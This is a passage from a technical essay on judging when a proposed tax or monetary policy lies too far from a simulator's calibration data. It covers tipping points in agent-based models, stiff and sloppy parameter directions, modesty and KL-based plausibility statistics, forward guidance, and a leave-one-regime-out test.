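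### Slow mixing

The bound is loosest when the economy soon forgets a disturbance, because displaced probability then returns quickly. A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends only on its current one, and it mixes slowly if its starting point continues to matter for a long time. Mathematicians who study how such chains respond to small changes in their transition probabilities obtain limits of the form

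change in the long-run distribution ≤ average change in one period's transitions / ρ,

where ρ is the minimum share of the difference between two starting distributions that disappears each period under the new policy. The argument is the same as before, except that the displaced probability shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ each period, so the total is 1/ρ instead of 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose each region is either in normal times or in a slump, and a new policy raises the yearly chance of entering a slump by 1 percentage point.

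| Chance of entering a slump | Chance of leaving one | Time in slumps, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 1% | 50% | 66.7% |
| From 25% to 26% | 25% | 50% | 51.0% |

In both rows, half the regions are in normal times, so the policy redirects 0.5 per cent of the probability each year. With two states, ρ is the sum of the two chances, 0.03 in the first row and 0.51 in the second. Dividing 0.5 by these gives 16.7 and 1 percentage points, which match the changes in the table.

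A version that uses Wasserstein distance suits rules with exact settings, because it depends on how far next year's state moves. In the debt example, ρ is k, the share of a difference in debt that disappears each year. Lowering k from 0.05 to 0.01 moves next year's gap by 0.10 points on average, and dividing by the new k gives an upper limit of 10 points. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 moves next year's gap by 0.37 points, more than three times as far, but the limit is 0.41 points. The actual Wasserstein distances are 3.1 and 0.12 points, so both limits are about three times too large, but their order is correct.

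Slow mixing also makes the calibration data less informative. With k = 0.05, a 200-year record of one country's debt gives an estimate of the average gap only about as precise as five independent observations would. An analyst could easily mistake a long stretch on one side of the target for the normal range.

### Accumulation, thresholds and shared tipping points

Slow mean reversion magnifies constant changes as well as random ones. Suppose the new budget also adds 0.1 points of GDP to debt every year. The average gap eventually settles at 0.1/k, which is 0.2 points when k is 0.5, 2 points when k is 0.05, and 10 points when k is 0.01. If k is zero, nothing offsets the extra borrowing and the gap grows indefinitely.

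Thresholds in people's responses can have large effects without any delay. Suppose parents work full time only if it leaves them at least 100 a week better off than part-time work, and a reform cuts that gain by 1 a week. If the gains are spread evenly between 50 and 150, 1 per cent of parents change their hours. If a means-tested benefit has left every parent with a gain between 100 and 101, all of them do. Individual thresholds therefore tend to average out when they differ between people, but they matter for a whole population when many people share one or when one person's decision affects the next person's.

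A policy can also contain thresholds of its own, especially if an optimisation program designed it. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied game-playing programs that estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. A single update to a program's parameters changed the chosen action in about 10 per cent of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. The estimates for the best and second-best actions are often so close that a slight revision reverses their order. A training method that widened these gaps reduced the number of changes, and making the estimates linear in the program's inputs reduced it sharply.

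In that study, different actions did not necessarily lead to different results. Late in training, each update still changed about 5 per cent of choices, even though performance had stopped changing.

### Tipping points in simulated economies

When people's decisions feed back on one another, an economy can have more than one stable state, and a small change in policy can move it from one to another. Agent-based models, which simulate individual firms or households that follow simple rules, give clear examples. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013), in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, studied an economy of firms, households and a bank. Firms adjust their prices and production to demand, and borrow when they cannot cover their wages. Firms with more debt relative to cash pay a higher interest rate. A firm borrows all it needs if the rate is below 5 per cent, progressively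 less as the rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent, and nothing above 10 per cent.

Gualdi and colleagues varied the policy parameter, the baseline interest rate, and averaged unemployment over 100,000 periods, discarding the first 50,000. Unemployment stayed low at baseline rates below 2.1 per cent and jumped to 100 per cent at that rate. No single firm's rule jumps there, because a firm reduces its borrowing gradually once its own rate passes 5 per cent. At a baseline of 2.1 per cent, a firm pays 5 per cent when its debt is about three times its cash. Firms that cannot borrow enough hire fewer people than demand would justify, but they face no such limit on firing when demand falls. Lower employment reduces spending, which leads other firms to cut production.

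The collapse can take a very long time. For baseline rates between 2.1 and 3.1 per cent, the measured averages fell between the two extremes, but only because the economy had not yet settled. If one period is a quarter, as Gualdi and colleagues suggest, the discarded part of each run alone lasts 12,500 years. A ministry that simulated ten years at 2.2 per cent might see a healthy economy, and that could be the right answer for its purposes.

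A simpler version of the model, Mark 0, has nine parameters besides the number of firms, but only two largely determine its long-run behaviour. One is the ratio of how fast firms hire when demand exceeds production to how fast they fire when demand falls short. The other is how much debt a firm can have before it goes bankrupt. With no debt limit, unemployment jumps from 0 to 100 per cent when the hiring-to-firing ratio falls below a critical value. Multiplying both speeds by the same factor affects only how quickly production fluctuates. These speeds describe firms' behaviour, but a reform of labour law could change them.

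Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2015), in *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model*, added a central bank to Mark 0. The bank follows a Taylor rule, which raises the interest rate when inflation or employment is above target and lowers it when either is below. Without the rule's responses, unemployment in the simulated economy was about 33 per cent. With both response coefficients at 0.5, unemployment fell to about 7 per cent, near the 5 per cent target, and inflation was on target. Doubling the coefficients to 1 caused large swings in unemployment and inflation. The debt rule behaves similarly when k approaches 2, because each correction overshoots and the next must undo it.

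The 2015 model also has a tipping point in the interest rate. Firms in debt become more reluctant to hire when the interest rate on loans exceeds inflation. At the strength of response that Gualdi and colleagues chose, a firm whose debt equals its wage bill stops hiring and doubles its rate of firing at a real interest rate of 8 per cent a year. When the baseline rate passed a critical value of about 1.3 per cent, the economy went from full employment to about 30 per cent unemployment. This critical value is lower when firms respond more strongly.

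These results show that plausible behaviour can produce tipping points, but they do not show where a real economy would tip. Gualdi and colleagues did not calibrate either model to data, and they expect only the qualitative pattern to be robust, not the coefficients at which instability begins. They contrast their findings with those of dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which many central banks use. In those models the dynamics are roughly linear, and only large outside shocks cause a crisis. A linear simulator cannot jump between two stable states, so an analyst who uses one to show that a small reform has small effects has partly assumed that result. Both kinds of model may fit data from an economy that has only had low unemployment.

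### Stiff and sloppy directions

A model can respond strongly to some combinations of parameters, which physicists call stiff directions, and hardly at all to others, which they call sloppy directions. With k fixed at 0.5, the earlier tax rule is 30 + 0.5 × (hours − 36), which leaves two parameters to change, the base rate of 30 and the reference hours of 36. Raising the base rate by 1 point and the reference hours by 2 leaves the rule unchanged, since both versions simplify to 12 + 0.5 × hours. Raising the base rate by 2 points and lowering the reference hours by 1 adds 2.5 points to the tax rate at any given hours. The two changes are at right angles in parameter space and have the same length, √5, so a limit on parameter distance would treat them alike.

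With many parameters, a computer has to find such directions. Naumann-Woleske and co-authors do this for agent-based models in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Agent-Based Models* (2021). Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the parameter values to investigate, and run the model until its starting point no longer matters.
2. Move each parameter slightly up and slightly down, and record how much the model's outputs change per unit of the parameter.
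3. Combine these sensitivities into a Hessian matrix, which describes how fast the mean squared change in outputs grows in every direction.
4. Compute the matrix's eigenvectors, the independent directions in which it stretches, and their eigenvalues, the amounts of stretch. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the stiffest direction.

When the tax rate is the only output, the eigenvalues for the base rate and reference hours are 1.25 and 0. The stiff direction raises the base rate by 2 for every 1 it subtracts from the reference hours, and the sloppy direction changes both in a way that leaves the rule unchanged.

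Random shocks make such small differences hard to measure in a simulation. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Agent-Based Models* reports that the ratios between the eigenvalues stabilize as runs get longer, especially when the analyst drops the early periods.

*Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024) reports that both agent-based and DSGE models depend on only a few stiff directions. In Mark 0, these directions point towards nearby tipping points, and an algorithm that follows them can explore the model's possible behaviours without spending runs on parameter combinations that change nothing. So a policy designer's limit on parameters should be tightest in the stiff directions.

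Whether a direction is stiff or sloppy depends on the point in parameter space and the outputs considered. Above the critical interest rate in the 2015 model, unemployment stays near 30 per cent whatever the limit on firms' debt, so the limit is sloppy there. Below the critical rate, the limit determines whether the economy has full employment, recurrent crises or persistent unemployment. An analyst who measured sensitivity only at high interest rates would wrongly conclude that the debt limit could be changed freely.

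### Large parameter changes that lead to familiar states

Some parameters have no effect because they apply only in states that nobody reaches. If the highest income in a country is 5 million, raising the tax rate on income above 10 million from 50 to 90 per cent changes a parameter by 40 points but doesn't change anyone's tax bill. Kanervisto and colleagues built a similar case in a grid-world, where two policies acted alike in every square they could reach but differently in squares behind a wall. Comparing their actions in every square gave a large distance, while comparing the squares they visited gave a distance of zero. Inactive parameters can become active later, for example if inflation pushes incomes above 10 million.

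Two rules can also agree exactly while their parameters differ, as the two versions of the tax rule do. The problem is worse for neural network policies, where swapping two internal units along with their connections changes many parameters but no actions. Galozy (2026) argues in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* that equivalence between policies must be based on observable behaviour, because their internal representations depend on how they were built.

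Under the debt rule, V depends only on (1 − k)², so k = 0.1 and k = 1.9 give the same long-run distribution of single-year gaps. A measure that compares single years therefore gives a distance of zero between them. But with k = 0.1, debt stays above or below the target for long periods, while with k = 1.9 the gap usually changes sign every year. If people respond to how debt is changing, the analyst needs a measure that compares pairs of successive years, which gives a nonzero distance.

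Parameter changes can also cancel for some people and not for others. Suppose a government replaces a tax of 20 per cent on income above 10,000 with one of 25 per cent on income above 16,000. Someone who earns 40,000 pays 6,000 under both. Someone who earns 20,000 pays 1,000 less, and someone who earns 80,000 pays 2,000 more. The average tax bill may hardly change. But the marginal rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent for everyone who earns more than 16,000, which could affect working hours. Whether the policy stays close to the data then depends on whether the state includes the marginal rate.

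Finally, people may barely respond to a policy. When Gualdi and colleagues made firms and households ignore interest rates, adding those rates to Mark 0 left its pattern of stable and unstable economies essentially unchanged. Randomness can have the same effect. In another of Kanervisto and colleagues' grid-worlds, as random movements replaced more of the policies' chosen movements, the states the policies visited became indistinguishable, although the distance between their actions stayed the same.

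That study also includes the opposite case, in which two policies act alike almost everywhere, but only one goes through a doorway. The other never reaches the far side, so the states they visit are far apart.

### What a limit on parameters can guarantee

To keep states close by limiting parameters, the analyst must also know how sensitive the states are to the parameters. If no state variable changes by more than C per unit of the parameter anywhere in the permitted range, a parameter change of d moves each state variable by at most C × d. For example, the standard deviation of the debt gap stays between 1.13 and 1.19 points when k is within 0.04 of 0.5, but ranges from 2.4 to 7.1 points when k is within 0.04 of 0.05. At a tipping point there is no finite C, so limiting the parameter change doesn't limit the change in states.

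The limit still has some uses. It needs no simulator, so model errors cannot weaken it, and anyone can check whether a proposal complies. For example, a cap on a tax rate restricts what the government can charge even if the legislature can't predict how the economy will respond.

Designers of learning programs have dealt with part of the problem by setting the limit in terms of actions. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, add random noise to a program's parameters so that it tries new behaviour. A suitable amount of noise is hard to choose directly because it depends on the network's design and on how sensitive the parameters have become during training. They therefore measure how much the noise changes the program's actions, then increase the noise if the change is below a threshold and reduce it if the change is above. A policy analyst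 could adjust a parameter limit in the same way, using the distance between simulated states instead of the distance between actions.

Limits on states take more computation to enforce during a search than limits on actions. Kanervisto and colleagues compared the two in training runs on a grid-world with doorways. They judged the limit on actions best suited to the task, although one of the state-based limits eventually reached the highest score and both did better than no limit. They concluded that comparing states requires too much sampling for routine use in training and is more useful for analysing finished policies. A tax designer could similarly search under a limit that takes little computation, then simulate the states of the few best proposals.

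Local sensitivity, the change in states per unit of each parameter, falls between these two in cost. Put the sensitivities in a table J, with a row for each state variable and a column for each parameter. If Δ is the list of proposed parameter changes, the predicted shift in the average state is JΔ, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is

Δ′J′S⁻¹JΔ,

where S is the covariance matrix of the calibration data. A limit on this quantity permits large moves in sloppy directions and small ones in stiff directions. In the tax rule, with a standard deviation of 3 points for recorded tax rates, the change that adds 2.5 points of tax scores 0.69 and the one that leaves the rule unchanged scores zero. With ten parameters, the table takes 20 sets of simulated runs, one above and one below the current value of each. Using the same random shocks in every set removes much of the noise.

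The table should cover the spread of each variable as well as its average. In the debt example, the average gap is zero for every stable value of k, so a table of averages would show no sensitivity to k. But each cut of 0.01 in k raises the standard deviation by about 0.31 points when k is 0.05 and 0.008 points when k is 0.5.

An analyst could use these figures to identify the dangerous change, but would underestimate its effect. Extrapolating the first figure linearly to k = 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 4.5 points, but the true value is 7.1 because the sensitivity rises as k falls. The error is worse near a tipping point. In the 2013 model, unemployment is still low at a baseline rate of 1.9 per cent, so its local sensitivity gives little sign of the collapse at 2.1. The ratio of hiring to firing, however, declines as the interest rate rises towards the critical value. An analyst who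 knew to include that ratio among the state variables would have some warning.

A safer check is to simulate several policies on the way from the old parameters to the new ones, such as baseline rates of 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3 per cent, and to extend each run until its results stop changing. A large difference between two neighbouring rates shows a tipping point, or at least a steep slope, between them. The analyst can then recommend a rate far enough below it to allow for uncertainty in its simulated location.

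## Two measures from monetary policy: modesty and scenario plausibility

A limit on how far the simulated states move assumes that people will keep responding to those states as they did in the data. The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas made in 1976, is that people's behaviour depends on what they expect policymakers to do, so behavioural parameters fitted to past data may no longer hold when a new policy changes those expectations. Central banks face this problem whenever they use a model to simulate an interest rate path they would not normally choose, and monetary economists have developed their own measures of when a path goes too far.

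### The modesty statistic

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, treat a proposed path as a series of policy shocks, the part of each decision that the bank's usual response to the economy does not explain. They measure each shock in standard deviations of past shocks. Let C_s be the effect of one standard shock on a variable such as output, s months later. After K months of shocks ε₁, …, ε_K, the projected effect is

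C₀ε_K + C₁ε_(K−1) + … + C_(K−1)ε₁.

Past shocks were independent with a variance of 1, so over K ordinary months the same sum has a standard deviation of √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C²_(K−1)). The modesty statistic is the projected effect divided by this standard deviation. As long as the bank behaves as before, the statistic has a standard normal distribution and falls above 2 or below −2 about 5 per cent of the time. When it is near or beyond either limit, people may start to think the bank has changed its behaviour.

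### A model with two regimes

To see when the warning is right, Leeper and Zha built a small model economy in which the central bank sometimes changes regime. Money grows by about 3 per cent a year in one regime and 13 per cent in the other. The low-growth regime lasts 30 years on average and the high-growth regime lasts ten. People observe money growth but not the regime, so they infer the regime by Bayes' rule, starting 98 per cent sure that it is the low-growth one. Each month, firms move their prices a tenth of the way towards a weighted average of the money supply they expect in future. A surprise increase in money therefore raises output until prices catch up.

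Leeper and Zha first calculate each policy's effect with beliefs fixed on the low-growth regime. This direct effect is what a model fitted to low-growth data would predict. They then let people update their beliefs and call the resulting change in the policy's effect the expectations-formation effect. It equals the error the fitted model would make by ignoring the change in beliefs.

The table shows their results after four years. Both kinds of effect are in standard deviations of the ordinary direct effect, so the direct effect in the table is the modesty statistic.

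| Regimes | Monthly shocks | Prices: statistic | Prices: expectations effect | Output: statistic | Output: expectations effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 2/3 for 48 months | 4.53 | 0.86 | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| Far apart | 8 for 4 months, then none | 5.34 | 0.04 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Far apart | 1/3 for 48 months | 2.07 | 0.16 | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Far apart, but high growth lasts only 1 year | 2/3 for 48 months | 4.53 | 0.30 | 3.45 | −1.20 |
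| Close together | 2/3 for 48 months | 4.54 | 0.02 | 3.32 | −0.06 |
| Close together | 8 for 4 months, then none | 5.55 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

The shocks in each of the first two rows total 32. The sustained path of small shocks has an output statistic of 3.45, and the change in beliefs cancels the entire output gain. The brief path of huge shocks has a statistic of 0.22 and hardly any expectations effect. For output, then, the statistic is larger for the path on which the fitted model would fail.

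The model's equations show why the output figures differ so much. They imply that a standard shock raises output after s months by about

0.75 × (1.23 × 0.9^s − 1.03 × 0.8^s) per cent.

This reaches about 0.3 per cent within half a year and is below 0.01 per cent after 44 months. By the end of the fourth year, the brief path's shocks barely affect output. The sustained path's many recent shocks together still raise output by about 3.5 per cent, compared with a standard deviation of only 1 per cent from ordinary shocks.

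Prices behave differently because money permanently raises them. They also take time to adjust. If a shock had its full effect on prices at once, only the total would matter and both paths would score 32/√48 = 4.6. The delay lowers the score of the sustained path, whose latest shocks have not yet had their full effect, and raises that of the brief one. The price statistic therefore does not separate the two paths, and it is higher for the path with the smaller expectations effect. An analyst who required every variable to be modest would reject both.

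### How people infer the regime

On the sustained path, people slowly become convinced that they are in the high-growth regime. Once money growth has settled at its new level, each month's figure is about 1.24 times as likely under the high-growth regime as under the low-growth one, so the odds of high growth double roughly every three months. By the end, people put the probability of the low-growth regime at 4 per cent. Firms then raise prices because they expect faster money growth, which removes the gain in output.

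On the brief path, they become convinced almost immediately that the regime has changed. But when the shocks stop, money growth falls back much faster than it would under the high-growth regime. The first month without a shock is about 400 times as likely under the low-growth regime, so confidence returns within a month or two.

That quick recovery depends on people considering only two regimes. After four shocks of eight standard deviations each, real households might well suspect a third, in which the bank is erratic. Leeper and Zha reply that it doesn't matter which regime people believe in for those few months. This is fair if people return to their earlier belief as soon as the shocks end, but a regime of occasional large shocks would remain plausible for some time afterwards.

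The ranking of the two paths also depends on the horizon. The same equations give the brief path an output statistic of about 16 after four months, and the statistic does not fall below 2 until month 28. For the sustained path, it is 1.3 after four months and passes 2 in month 10. A ministry concerned with the coming year would therefore rank the paths in the opposite order from one concerned with the fourth year.

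### Necessary but not sufficient

When the regimes are closer together, the sustained path still has an output statistic of 3.32, but the expectations effect is only −0.06. Leeper and Zha based these regimes on American data, with average money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 per cent. In the high-growth regime, policy shocks are larger and money growth returns to its average faster, so each month of a long run of steady, rapid growth is about 0.89 times as likely there as in the low-growth regime. People therefore have no reason to change their beliefs about which regime is in place, even though the policy raises prices by 19 per cent and output by 4 per cent.

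This is why Leeper and Zha call a large statistic a necessary but not sufficient condition for the Lucas critique to matter in practice. Their fourth row supports the same caution, because making the high-growth regime short-lived reduces the expectations effect on output from −3.50 to −1.20 without changing the statistic. The statistic is calculated from the old regime alone, so it does not reflect which other regimes people think possible.

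Leeper and Zha note that a policy can cause trouble even if its direct effect is small. If people are already unsure of the current regime, such a policy can change their beliefs enough to do so. This exception is a problem for judging major reforms, because the government proposing one has often just taken office, when people may still be unsure of the regime.

### The Federal Reserve in 1990

Leeper and Zha also applied the statistic to a model fitted to American data. In September 1990 the federal funds rate, the main policy rate of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), was 8.20 per cent. Holding it there for four years gives statistics of −7.09 for output, −4.51 for prices and 6.69 for unemployment.

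Keeping the rate at 8.20 per cent is a less cautious policy than it sounds, because in this model the Fed would have to tighten again and again to do it. A shock that tightens policy keeps the rate up for only about eight months, and after eighteen months weaker demand and lower inflation have pulled it well below where it started. The shocks needed to hold the rate constant average 1.5 standard deviations in the third year and more than 2 in the fourth.

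Leeper and Zha then considered a rise of half a percentage point in October 1990 and another quarter point from November to January. The statistics after four years are −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices, so this policy is modest. It still raises the estimated probability of a recession in 1991 to 53 per cent, from 27 per cent under the Fed's actual path.

A modest policy can also come with a poor forecast. The modesty statistics for the Fed's actual path are below 0.2, but the model gave a 53 per cent chance that inflation would exceed 5.5 per cent in 1992, and inflation fell to 3 per cent. The statistic concerns only errors caused by a change in beliefs about policy, and forecasts can be wrong for many other reasons.

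### Plausibility as a biased coin

The modesty statistic covers one policy instrument and one outcome at a time. *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2018) proposes a measure for a whole scenario. It uses structural vector autoregressions (SVARs), linear models that predict each variable from recent values of all of them and attribute the prediction errors to independent shocks, such as changes in demand or policy. A scenario specifies a path for some variables, such as the interest rate, and which shocks may depart from their usual distribution to produce it.

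Their measure is the KL divergence of the scenario's shocks from their normal distribution. Let n be the number of shocks in each period and h the number of periods, so that there are nh shocks in all. Normally each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, independently of the others. If the scenario gives them means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the divergence in nats is

z = ½ × (tr Σ + μ′μ − nh − ln det Σ),

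where tr Σ is the sum of the variances, μ′μ is the sum of the squared means, and det Σ is the determinant of Σ. If the scenario leaves the variances and correlations unchanged, everything except μ′μ cancels and z is half the sum of the squared means.

Few people know whether 10 nats is a lot. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues therefore convert z into the bias of a coin, adapting an idea from the statistician Robert McCulloch. They ask what probability of heads, q, would make nh tosses of the biased coin as different from nh tosses of a fair one as the scenario's shocks are from normal shocks. The divergence between the coins is −(nh/2) × ln(4q(1 − q)). Setting this equal to z and solving gives

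q = ½ × (1 + √(1 − e^(−2z/nh))).

A q of 0.5 means that the scenario doesn't change the shocks, and a q close to 1 means that it changes them drastically. The table lists the values from their applications. For each value, the last column gives the shift in the mean of every shock, in standard deviations, that would produce the same q if the variances didn't change.

| Scenario | q | Equivalent shift in every shock |
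|---|---|---|
| A recession without a financial shock | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Inflation makes up a past shortfall within five years | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| The Fed delays its 2004 rate rises by a year, without advance notice | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| The same delay, with advance notice allowed | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| The Fed cuts its rate to 1% and holds it for two years | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| A recession driven by a financial shock | 0.86 | 0.85 |
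| The same cut to 1%, with no uncertainty about the path or other shocks | 1 | None large enough |

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues describe 0.83 as unlikely but not completely implausible. They give no cut-off like the 2 of the modesty statistic.

The two recessions follow the same path for output and unemployment, taken from a Fed stress test. They differ in q because financial shocks large enough to cause a recession were rare in the data. Comparing only output and unemployment would not reveal this difference.

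The last row needs care because a value of q = 1 may reflect only how the analyst set up the scenario. If the analyst fixes a path exactly, some combination of shocks has no variance left, so det Σ is zero, z is infinite and q = 1, even if the path is identical to the model's central forecast. Allowing the normal amount of uncertainty around the path avoids the problem.

### Why the measures disagree

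Leeper and Zha divide the accumulated effect of the policy shocks by that effect's normal variation. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues present their own measure as a generalisation of Leeper and Zha's, but they describe the earlier measure, not quite correctly, as showing how unusual the shocks are. Measuring the shocks instead of their accumulated effect is enough to reverse the ranking of Leeper and Zha's two main paths.

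Neither paper makes the comparison, but the arithmetic is short. For a single series of policy shocks over 48 months with unchanged variance, z is ½ × 48 × (2/3)² = 10.7 nats for the sustained path and ½ × 4 × 8² = 128 nats for the brief path.

| Shocks | KL divergence | q | Output statistic after 48 months | Expectations effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for 48 months | 10.7 nats | 0.80 | 3.45 | −3.50 |
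| 8 for 4 months, then none | 128 nats | 0.999 | 0.22 | −0.17 |

The KL divergence is twelve times as large for the brief path as for the sustained path. The brief path has a twelfth as many shocks, but each is twelve times as large and so contributes 144 times as much to the divergence. Unlike the divergence, the output statistic depends on when the shocks occur and how long their effects last, and after four years the effects of the brief path have nearly disappeared.

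In this model, the output statistic is better than KL for judging whether changed beliefs will make a four-year forecast of output less accurate. KL is better for the first few months, when the brief path has convinced people that the regime has changed. Its warning also does not depend on the choice of outcome, whereas under the modesty statistic the brief path is modest for output and extreme for prices.

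Another weakness of KL here is that squaring the shocks removes their signs. Suppose the central bank alternates between shocks of +2/3 and −2/3 for 48 months. The divergence is again 10.7 nats and q is again 0.80, but the output statistic is only about 0.03. This alternating path looks like ordinary noise, while 48 shocks in the same direction look like a new policy. An analyst who uses q should at least report whether the shocks mostly have the same sign.

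The value of q also depends on how many shocks the analyst counts. The modest tightening of 1990 required shocks of 2.3, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.9, which give a divergence of 5.0 nats. q is 0.98 over those four months alone and 0.72 over the full four-year forecast. It falls to 0.59 if the analyst also counts the other five shocks in Leeper and Zha's six-variable model. Dividing by nh stops q from approaching 1 merely because a scenario is long, but it also averages a few large shocks with many ordinary ones, which lowers q.

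Both measures are hard to apply to tax policy. A shock is a departure from how governments usually set tax rates, so the analyst first has to estimate that usual behavior. If past governments followed no consistent rule, as may well be true of the 20 regions in the earlier example, the standard deviation of the shocks will mostly reflect how badly the estimated rule fits, and almost any proposal will look modest.

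### Forward guidance

The models that many central banks use produce strange results for forward guidance, a bank's announcement of how it expects to set future interest rates. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, cites a standard model in which a credible promise to keep rates 4 percentage points lower for two years immediately raises annual inflation by about 50 percentage points. Economists call such results the forward guidance puzzle. Some have responded by changing the model's assumptions about how firms set prices or how far people believe the announcement.

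Harrison, an economist at the Bank of England, suggests instead that the experiments are too extreme for the model. He tests them with a version of the modesty statistic that covers several outcomes at once, which Adolfson and co-authors had developed for forecasts with a constant interest rate:

M = d′Ω⁻¹d.

Here d contains the changes the announcement makes to the forecasts of next quarter's inflation and GDP growth, and Ω is the covariance matrix of the changes that are typical under the model. M is a squared Mahalanobis distance computed on effects instead of states, so with two outcomes the 5 per cent threshold is again 5.99.

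Harrison fitted a model of the American economy to data from 1984 to 2008 and asked what would follow if the Fed announced a low interest rate from the start of 2009. The table gives the probability that ordinary policy announcements would have effects at least as unusual as those of this one. In the middle column, the announcement covers only the quarters when the rate is low. In the last column, it can also include news about later rates, up to three years ahead.

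| Announced policy | News about the low-rate period only | News about all three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points below the forecast for one year | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 0.125% for one year | 0.0008 | 0.037 |
| 0.125% for two years | About 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.125% for three years | About 0 | The same announcement |

Only the small cut passes at the 5 per cent level. (Harrison gives "less than 0.01%" in the text for the one-year policy, but the 0.0008 in his figure is 0.08 per cent.) The experiments with the most implausible results are also the ones that people in the model would consider most unlike normal policy, which supports his explanation of the puzzle.

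The two columns differ because people also care about what happens after the period of low rates. For the two-year policy, an announcement covering only the low-rate period raises GDP by up to 6 per cent and inflation by 4 points. When the announcement can cover all three years, it includes somewhat higher rates in the third year, and GDP rises by only about 1 per cent even though the interest rate is the same for the first two years. A policy specified for two years, with the rest left to the model, is therefore incomplete.

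Harrison also shows how to constrain an announcement so that it just passes the test. One method is to choose the interest rate path closest to the desired one that still passes. For the three-year policy, this path rises sharply in the twelfth quarter, and the effects on growth and inflation become believable. The method helps to find how much of a proposal the model can assess. It is not evidence that the smaller effects are correct, because the constraint itself keeps them near their normal size.

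A policy with larger effects can be more modest. When Harrison keeps the two-year policy as announced but constrains the later rates, the initial effect on inflation roughly doubles, yet the announcement becomes more modest. Monetary policy usually moves growth and inflation in the same direction, and the unconstrained announcement raised growth with too little inflation to fit that pattern. Separate modesty statistics for each variable would not detect this mismatch.

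The test still depends on judgement, because Harrison chooses the two outcomes, the one-quarter horizon and the 5 per cent level, and he acknowledges that such choices may affect the results. He also assumes that the Fed's behaviour was stable from 1984 to 2008, a period that ends in a financial crisis. He points out that people in that crisis may have reasonably expected the Fed to do something extraordinary, so an immodest announcement might not have surprised them.

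### Local projections and the length of a policy

A more recent approach replaces the complete model with local projections, which are regressions that predict an outcome several months ahead directly from a shock or a policy path. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026) shows that these regressions give the same answers as a vector autoregression or a linear structural model with the same responses to shocks, if the economy is linear and people's responses do not change. Agreement between these methods is therefore not evidence that a proposal is close enough to the data.

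Wang's plausibility check is a diagnostic rather than a formal test. The analyst works out the policy shocks needed to produce the proposed path and reports their size and persistence alongside the forecast. Suppose a standard shock raises the interest rate by 0.25 percentage points immediately, and a fifth of the remaining effect disappears each month. To raise the rate by 1 point, the central bank needs an initial shock 4 times the standard size. One month later, 0.8 points of the increase remain, so it needs another shock 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 times the standard size, and it needs the same shock each month to hold the rate there.

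When Wang calculated how the Fed could keep its rate from responding to news about oil supply for 3, 12 or 24 months, he found a similar pattern, with most of the intervention coming early.

In Wang's view, a sequence of surprises is most credible when the period is short and the shocks are moderate. Large, persistent shocks in one direction suggest a new regime, so people may revise their expectations. The alternative is to assume that people learn the whole path at the start, but then the analyst must identify enough separate kinds of policy news to reproduce every month of the path. Most studies can identify only one or two.

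The method yields the shocks explicitly, so an analyst can calculate the coin measure from them. The table shows this measure for a 1-point increase in the interest rate, with unchanged variances.

| Months at the higher rate | Shocks | KL divergence | q over those months | q over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, then 0.8 twice | 8.6 nats | 0.999 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 4, then 0.8 eleven times | 11.5 nats | 0.96 | 0.89 |
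| 24 | 4, then 0.8 twenty-three times | 15.4 nats | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If the analyst counts only the months in which the policy applies, the longest policy looks the most plausible, because the large first shock is averaged with more small ones. This ranking is the opposite of the ranking by total divergence and of Wang's advice. Counting the same 24 months for every policy restores the expected order. Values of q are therefore comparable only between scenarios with the same number of periods and the same set of shocks.

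## Does a larger distance mean a larger error?

A distance measure helps a ministry only if the simulator's predictions get worse as the distance grows. An analyst can check this on past reforms. In the United States, for example, the top federal income tax rate fell from 50 per cent in 1986 to 28 per cent in 1988. They could fit a simulator to data up to 1986, predict hours worked and incomes under the lower rate, and compare the error with the distance. The error bounds given earlier cannot replace this test, because they cover only the worst case.

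### Withholding a policy regime

The test has five steps:

1. Divide the calibration data into regimes, the periods or regions that shared one policy.
2. Remove one regime and refit the simulator's behavioural parameters to the rest.
3. Run the refitted simulator under the removed policy and measure how far the simulated states lie from the remaining data.
4. Compare the predictions with what actually happened.
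5. Repeat for every regime and plot the errors against each distance measure.

Step 3 uses simulated states, errors included, because the analyst would have had nothing else before the reform.

Suppose the 200 region-years in the tax example fall into four regimes of 50, with tax rates of 22.5, 27.5, 32.5 and 37.5 per cent. Suppose also that the curved model of weekly hours is true, so hours fall faster as taxes rise, but the analyst fits a straight line. Leaving out random variation, the test gives these results:

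| Withheld tax rate | Predicted hours | Actual hours | Error | Distance to the nearest remaining rate | Distance from the centre of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 37.64 | 37.22 | 0.42 | 5 points | 2.4 standard deviations |
| 27.5% | 36.29 | 36.47 | 0.18 | 5 points | 0.5 standard deviations |
| 32.5% | 35.29 | 35.47 | 0.18 | 5 points | 0.5 standard deviations |
| 37.5% | 34.64 | 34.22 | 0.42 | 5 points | 2.4 standard deviations |

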